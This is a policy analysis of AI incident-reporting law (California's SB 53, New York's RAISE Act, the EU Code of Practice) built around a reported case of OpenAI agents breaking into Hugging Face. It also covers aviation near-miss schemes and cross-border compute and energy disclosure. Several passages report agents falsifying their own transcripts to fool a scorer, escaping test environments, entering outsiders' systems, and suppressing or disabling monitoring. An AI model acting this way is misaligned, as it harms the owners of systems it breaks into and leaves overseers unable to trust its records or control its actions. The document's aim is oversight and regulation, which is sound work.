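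Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. Some made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained such falsifications, all of them small. This is deception, and OpenAI's researchers would need accurate transcripts to monitor the agents.

OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not to escape supervision, and that a few false entries didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. The state could answer that the same agents had just attacked another company without any human directing them. The text supports either reading, and no court has ruled on it. Snow spoke 16 days before the findings on falsified transcripts came out, so he may not have taken them into account.

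The models must also count as frontier models. OpenAI has not published their training compute, but models this capable probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. One of them was an internal prototype, but SB 53 also covers unreleased models.

OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible. If the break-in was reportable and OpenAI discovered it that day, California's reporting deadline would have been 5 August. If the RAISE Act had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have been 24 July.

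The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack involving their model, so a report would have been due by 26 July. OpenAI has signed the Code, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not a prototype. The case for a report is therefore stronger in Europe, although OpenAI could dispute whether the damage was serious enough to meet the Act's definition. Any report would be confidential, and it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed one. The AI Office could not impose fines until 2 August.

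### No published count, and a lawsuit under other laws

Cal OES has an online portal for reports under SB 53, but by early December 2026 it had not published how many it had received. The first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. No enforcement action under the law appears to be public either. The public therefore can't tell whether any qualifying incidents have occurred or whether developers have reported them.

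The best available figure comes from an investigation in which OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

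Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems. He also brings a public nuisance claim, arguing that unsafe testing endangers the public. Neither claim depends on a breach of SB 53.

By relying on these older laws, the state avoids the question of whether the break-in was reportable. It wants $2,500 for each violation it proves, so it would need 400 violations to match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. It could reach that number quickly if a court counted each consumer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The state also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

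Much of California's case against OpenAI concerns missing information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published as evidence of openness. No court has ruled on the allegations.

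The complaint also describes an incident that might fit the deception category better than the break-in does. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deception while doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply, but the state would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

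### Proposals to widen the duty

SB 53 is narrow partly because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after Meta and OpenAI had opposed it. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". When Newsom signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of what developers would have to report, and the break-in involved both.

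CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that, after the break-in, advocates of stricter regulation called for a lower threshold. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that these include a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack".

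OpenAI has also changed its position. Two years after opposing SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, it said it would commit to third-party monitoring. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The voluntary framework's threshold for disclosure is considerably lower than SB 53's. But Reuters also found that OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after outside researchers had discovered them.

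Newsom's panel of four experts published its recommendations on 18 November. The panel recommended expanding incident reporting, cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

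The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because the deadline applies only to reportable incidents. The recommendations aren't law, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law.

### Should near misses count?

The strongest reason to include near misses is that catastrophes are rare and regulators shouldn't have to wait for one. With a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, a reporting system could go years without a report while developers repeatedly lost control of their agents in ways that happened to do little harm. Reports of these failures would also help other developers. The flaw that let OpenAI's agents out was in another company's software, and anyone else using that software could have had the same problem.

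A reporting threshold low enough to cover near misses would also help a regulator find out why some developers have disclosed no failures to contain their models. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures. Meta has since reported that its systems broke into places they shouldn't have.

Industry groups object to the burden. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued that SB 53 already makes developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". Filling in Cal OES's four items can't take long, but deciding which events qualify could, because a developer may run tens of thousands of agents at once and many of them will try something they shouldn't.

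The number of reports would depend heavily on what counts as one incident. If all of OpenAI's 80 losses of control had occurred in one year, Cal OES would have received about three reports a fortnight from the company, far fewer than the thousands of crash reports that the federal road safety agency handles each year. But the break-in at Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. Without a rule for grouping related events, two developers with the same record could report very different numbers. The OECD's format for describing incidents would help with the contents of a report, but it wouldn't ensure that companies count incidents the same way.

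Investigating the incidents would take far more work than collecting reports of them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this one investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. At that rate, investigating all 80 incidents would cost $32 million in computing alone. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

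A law could combine two reporting thresholds, roughly as American crash reporting already does. Developers would report within 48 hours if an agent entered an outsider's systems or disabled monitoring, and would send a quarterly log of attempts that their safeguards stopped.

Security is another reason to be cautious about publishing incident reports. SB 53 justifies its confidentiality rules on the grounds that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good argument for withholding details of an unfixed flaw from the public, but not for hiding the flaw from the regulator.

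Fear of liability is the hardest objection to answer, because a company can reduce its legal risk by not looking for incidents or not writing them down. Other developers will have noticed that Bonta, in his public statement about the lawsuit, used OpenAI's own number when he called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents".

Suppose that reporting a near miss exposes a developer to an expected $10 million in legal costs. If it stays silent, there is a one-in-five chance that the incident comes out anyway, which would bring the same costs plus SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Silence then has an expected cost of

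0.2 × ($10 million + $1 million) = $2.2 million.

A company that cared only about money would therefore not report. Raising the penalty to $40 million would make reporting and not reporting cost the same. Alternatively, if the law cut the legal cost of a promptly reported near miss to $2 million, reporting would be cheaper even with the present penalty.

### How aviation gets pilots to report mistakes

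In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The following year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

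Pilots have a strong incentive to take part. If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will normally waive the fine or suspension. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime or an accident, and if the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

Before SB 53 became law, a 2025 report by California's experts recommended mandatory incident reporting by developers, voluntary reporting by users, and a government-run system similar to those in aviation and healthcare, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. SB 53 includes the first two, requiring developers to report incidents to Cal OES and allowing members of the public to do so. It offers developers confidentiality but no immunity, and the attorney general, who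 enforces the law, may share their reports with other authorities.

Copying the aviation scheme for AI would be difficult. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot because it controls the licence. A developer also has to worry about shareholders, customers and the attorneys general of other states, several of whom are already investigating OpenAI. Cal OES couldn't protect it from all of them, so a promise that covered only California would be much less valuable. Immunity is also easier for a company to abuse than for an individual, because a developer could report every failure promptly and keep testing in the same unsafe way. The FAA's five-year condition would be too strict for a company that loses control of its agents 80 times, but some limit on repeated failures of the same kind would be necessary.

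Immunity would also have to exclude harm to outsiders, as the FAA's excludes accidents. OpenAI would then have had no protection for the break-in at Hugging Face, but it could have had some for earlier incidents that stayed within its own network. Reports of those incidents might have prompted someone to ask how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents, but they might also have changed nothing. A model from Anthropic escaped its test environment in April and Anthropic made that public, but OpenAI's agents still escaped theirs three months later.

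## When disclosure rules can work across borders

An AI developer can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third, but most disclosure rules cover only some of these activities. Ebert and colleagues surveyed environmental rules in ten jurisdictions, along with the work of international bodies. All ten have some form of greenhouse gas reporting for certain industries, although the survey lists the American rules as not enforced. Only the EU and Japan have compulsory transparency rules for the computing sector, and only the EU has any for individual AI models.

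Ebert and colleagues warn that developers may place their computing where disclosure rules are weak while serving users everywhere. Differences in thresholds make this easy. In the United Arab Emirates, emissions reporting is compulsory above 500,000 tonnes a year. On a grid that emits 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a data centre would have to draw about 160 megawatts all year to reach that threshold. The EU's database covers sites of half a megawatt or more.

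There is little evidence that developers move to avoid disclosure. Electricity matters far more to them. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) puts the average wait for a large new grid connection in established European and North American hubs at seven to ten years. Filling in an energy form is trivial by comparison. But if a data centre moves abroad for power, its old reporting rules no longer apply.

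### China, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom

These were the main national rules in early 2026:

| Country | Energy | AI models | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Efficiency standards for data centres, with no public reporting | Public chatbots must register, but without publishing compute or energy | Serious cyber incidents go to the authorities within four hours |
| Japan | Large energy users, including data centres, report consumption and plans | No compute or energy reporting | The government may investigate AI harms and ask companies to cooperate |
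| South Korea | Large energy users report consumption | Developers above 10^26 operations report on risk management to a ministry | The same developers need a system for handling safety incidents |
| United Kingdom | Large companies report energy and emissions, with no figure for data centres | No compute or energy reporting | No AI-specific duty |

Japan's rules are the closest to the EU's. They set a PUE target of 1.4 for data centres by 2030, with possible fines. Ebert and colleagues consider this target only moderately ambitious, and Germany requires 1.3 from its older sites by the same year.

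South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the only one of these laws with a compute threshold. It also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, so the ministry has someone to contact. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### A legal hook that reaches foreign developers

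*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) predicts that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. To demand one from a foreign company, a government needs a legal connection to that company, such as a sale, a site, a stock listing or revenue.

Suppose a private company in Singapore trains a model in the UAE using 2 × 10^26 operations. It rents servers in Germany to run the model and sells access in New York, where it earns $600 million a year.

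| Hook | Rule | What it captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site | EU data centre database | The German building's energy use, mixed with that of other tenants |
| Site | UAE emissions reporting | Probably nothing, since the training run causes about 41,000 tonnes |
| Sale | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents |
| Stock listing | ISSB-based climate rules | Nothing, because the company is private |
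| Revenue | California's SB 253 | Nothing, because it covers only American companies |

Suppose a company trains a model in the UAE and no authority learns how much energy the training used. If the company also offered the model in France, the EU's AI Act would require it to record its training compute and energy. A rule that applies to sales is therefore the hardest to avoid by moving computers to another country.

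According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. New York has the strongest legal basis for this. Its RAISE Act expressly covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. California's SB 53 doesn't define its territory, and California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state.

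New York will also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement naming their owners and contacts and renew it at least every two years. The regulator will publish a list of the developers that file. The EU had no such list for its data centres, so nobody could calculate a reliable reporting rate.

A disclosure rule triggered by sales does not cover a model that has not been sold. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was an unreleased prototype. SB 53 covers unreleased models, but if a company had built and used such a model only in the UAE, neither the AI Act nor the RAISE Act would clearly require a report, even if the model attacked a server in Paris.

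### The same units and the same boundaries

Governments have come closest to agreement on compute. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU uses the same unit but sets its threshold for systemic risk ten times lower, at 10^25. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

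The laws still differ on which computing to count. The introductory text of the AI Act includes computing used to generate synthetic training data. California's *SB 53* (2025) lists the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning, but doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, its total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the AI Act but arguably only 8 × 10^25 under *SB 53*, which would leave it below California's threshold.

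New York's original law also covered models produced by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a frontier model's outputs. The amended version doesn't, so a developer could copy many of a frontier model's abilities without reaching the threshold.

From 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to these definitions every year. It must align them with federal definitions where those suit the law's purpose, but it only has to consider international standards.

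The ISO/IEC 30134 series of international standards gives data centres common methods for calculating PUE and water efficiency, but these methods can't separate AI from other computing. Tanner and colleagues report that the engineering association IEEE is developing a standard, P7100, that would separate them.

Even in a common unit, developers' figures aren't comparable if they include different stages of the work. DeepSeek put the cost of training its R1 model at about $294,000, using 512 chips. Tanner and colleagues note that this figure covered only the final stage. Training the base model had taken about 2,048 chips and two months.

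### One report for several authorities

Developers would not have to write a separate report for every government if governments accepted compliance with each other's equivalent rules. California's SB 53 allows this for federal rules on incident reporting. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then choose to comply with SB 53 by meeting the federal standards, but if it makes that choice and fails to meet them, it violates SB 53. California could therefore enforce even voluntary federal guidance against developers that choose to follow it.

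The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving reports of incidents at its own companies. New York's version uses almost the same test, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but avoids this problem by requiring developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it, Cooley notes. Neither clause is of much use yet, because Congress hasn't passed a law requiring such reports.

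Neither state's clause covers foreign rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* describes an August 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to harmonise state rules with federal and international frameworks. OpenAI suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

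But a company that signs the Code only promises to report. OpenAI has signed it, so under this proposal any report on the Hugging Face break-in could have gone confidentially to the EU's AI Office and never reached California. It would be safer for California to accept a copy of the EU report, with an extra page for anything that only SB 53 covers. Climate reporting has precedents for both choices. California's climate-risk law accepts reports in the ISSB's format, while the SEC refused to accept them in place of its own.

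### Sharing reports without exposing secrets

Authorities can share reports only if the law lets them and the recipient can keep the reports confidential. SB 53 allows Cal OES and the attorney general to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Before sending a report, they must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

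This list leaves out foreign governments. If a Californian developer's model disabled a hospital in Lyon, Cal OES could send the report to the US federal government but would have no express power to send it to the French government. The AI Act, by contrast, allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

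One government's secrecy rules also don't bind another government that receives a document. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but a federal agency that received one would have to apply federal law to any request for it. Authorities can reduce the risk of disclosure by sharing less. For example, they could warn every government about a flaw in widely used software the same day without naming the developer that found it, much as NASA removes pilots' names from its reports on near misses.

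### Checks and fines

A government that accepts a foreign report also relies on whoever checked it. This can work, as in the EU's carbon market, where accredited verifiers check the emissions of industrial sites in many countries under common rules.

AI has no comparable system. In September 2026, California passed the first American laws on who may audit AI companies, but the laws don't require any developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors must register from 2029, although Governor Newsom has moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors are barred from checking their own earlier work and must keep their records for at least ten years. New York dropped its audit requirement before the RAISE Act took effect.

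Maximum fines vary widely between jurisdictions. The AI Act's is 3 per cent of revenue, or $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original law. California's is $1 million per violation. A developer with limited time therefore has good reason to take the most care over its European report.

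### The fight over state laws

Other governments have little reason to build their rules around an American report if the duty to file it may soon disappear. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws 99 to 1 in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But that December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

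The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president can't cancel state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the White House can discourage new ones. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

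Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way if it does. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, areas that make up most of SB 53.

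On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. That version has better prospects in the new Congress, though Trump could still veto it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. A federal minimum could help with equivalence, because California and New York would then have a federal rule to designate.

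### Trade pressure and rivalry with China

The EU's rules also face pressure from Washington. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions in response to EU digital rules, and named Mistral among the possible targets. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI, but European companies had also lobbied for a delay, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed. The requirement to record a model's compute and energy did not change.

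Rivalry between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle to any worldwide disclosure rule. Each government treats computing capacity as a strategic asset, so exchanging annual compute reports would be close to exchanging arms control declarations. Neither has much reason to show the other where its largest clusters are or how fast they are growing.

Incidents are the exception so far. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Both countries would benefit from a quick explanation if one side's AI agents broke into the other's systems, since the victim might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack.

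A channel between governments can carry only what each government knows. The United States has no federal law that makes developers report AI incidents, so its officials would depend on what companies report voluntarily or what California passes on. China's rules on cyber incidents should give its officials faster notice, but those rules cover attacks on networks and may miss other failures of AI systems. The announced channel does not require either country to publish anything.

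### One baseline or competing rules

Ebert and colleagues want a Global AI Compact, coordinated through the United Nations, that would apply the same disclosure rules everywhere. Developers could then no longer escape a rule by moving their computers, and readers could compare figures from different countries. Rival governments have agreed on disclosure rules before. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it.

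Industry's case for uniform rules is mainly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This concern is reasonable for AI laws in general, but much less so for frontier incident reporting, which applies only to the few companies that train the largest models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position, in which states try new policies while working towards harmonised rules.

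The best argument for competing rules is that nobody yet knows which definitions work. If every government had adopted SB 53's definition of an incident in 2025, the Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable anywhere. Instead, New York shortened the deadline, Illinois added audits, and California is now considering a broader definition. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" for this reason.

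Competing rules can also converge without a treaty. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company sees state laws as a possible blueprint for a national standard. But these three states already wanted similar rules, so their example is weak evidence that a country competing for data centres would copy them.

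Units and counting rules are worth standardising early across countries, because figures collected in different ways are hard to reconcile later. Governments can keep experimenting with deadlines, thresholds and fines, since differences in these don't make the figures less comparable.

### An illustrative common report

The form below is an illustration, not an existing proposal. The entries for the Singaporean company are invented, assuming that its model handles 250 million requests a day at 1 watt-hour each and that experiments use half as much energy as the final training run.

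| Field | Example entry | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, model and contact | Company name, model name, New York representative | Public |
| Training compute, including synthetic data | 2 × 10^26 operations | Authorities, with the order of magnitude public |
| Training energy, including cooling | 117 GWh for the final run, 59 GWh for experiments | Public |
| Yearly inference energy, including rented servers | 91 GWh | Public after a year |
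| Yearly requests and hours of agent work | 91 billion requests, 20 million hours | Authorities |
| Share of energy by country | UAE 66%, Germany 34% | Public, with exact sites for authorities only |
| Location-based emissions and water used on site | 93,000 tonnes, 110 million litres | Public |
| Incidents and near misses, counted separately | 2 incidents, 35 near misses | Public |
| Details of each incident, including how the developer found it | Date, cause, harm and method of detection | Authorities, with a public summary once any flaw is fixed |
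| Methods and outside checks | Measurement standard, auditor's name and what the auditor checked | Public |

Ebert and colleagues found no jurisdiction that requires developers to publish their inference energy or the location of their computing. A rule that delayed publication by a year and kept request counts confidential would make it harder for a rival to work out the current cost of serving a request. Listing countries instead of sites would address most of the security objection, but a town that wanted to know about its own data centre would still need a local rule.
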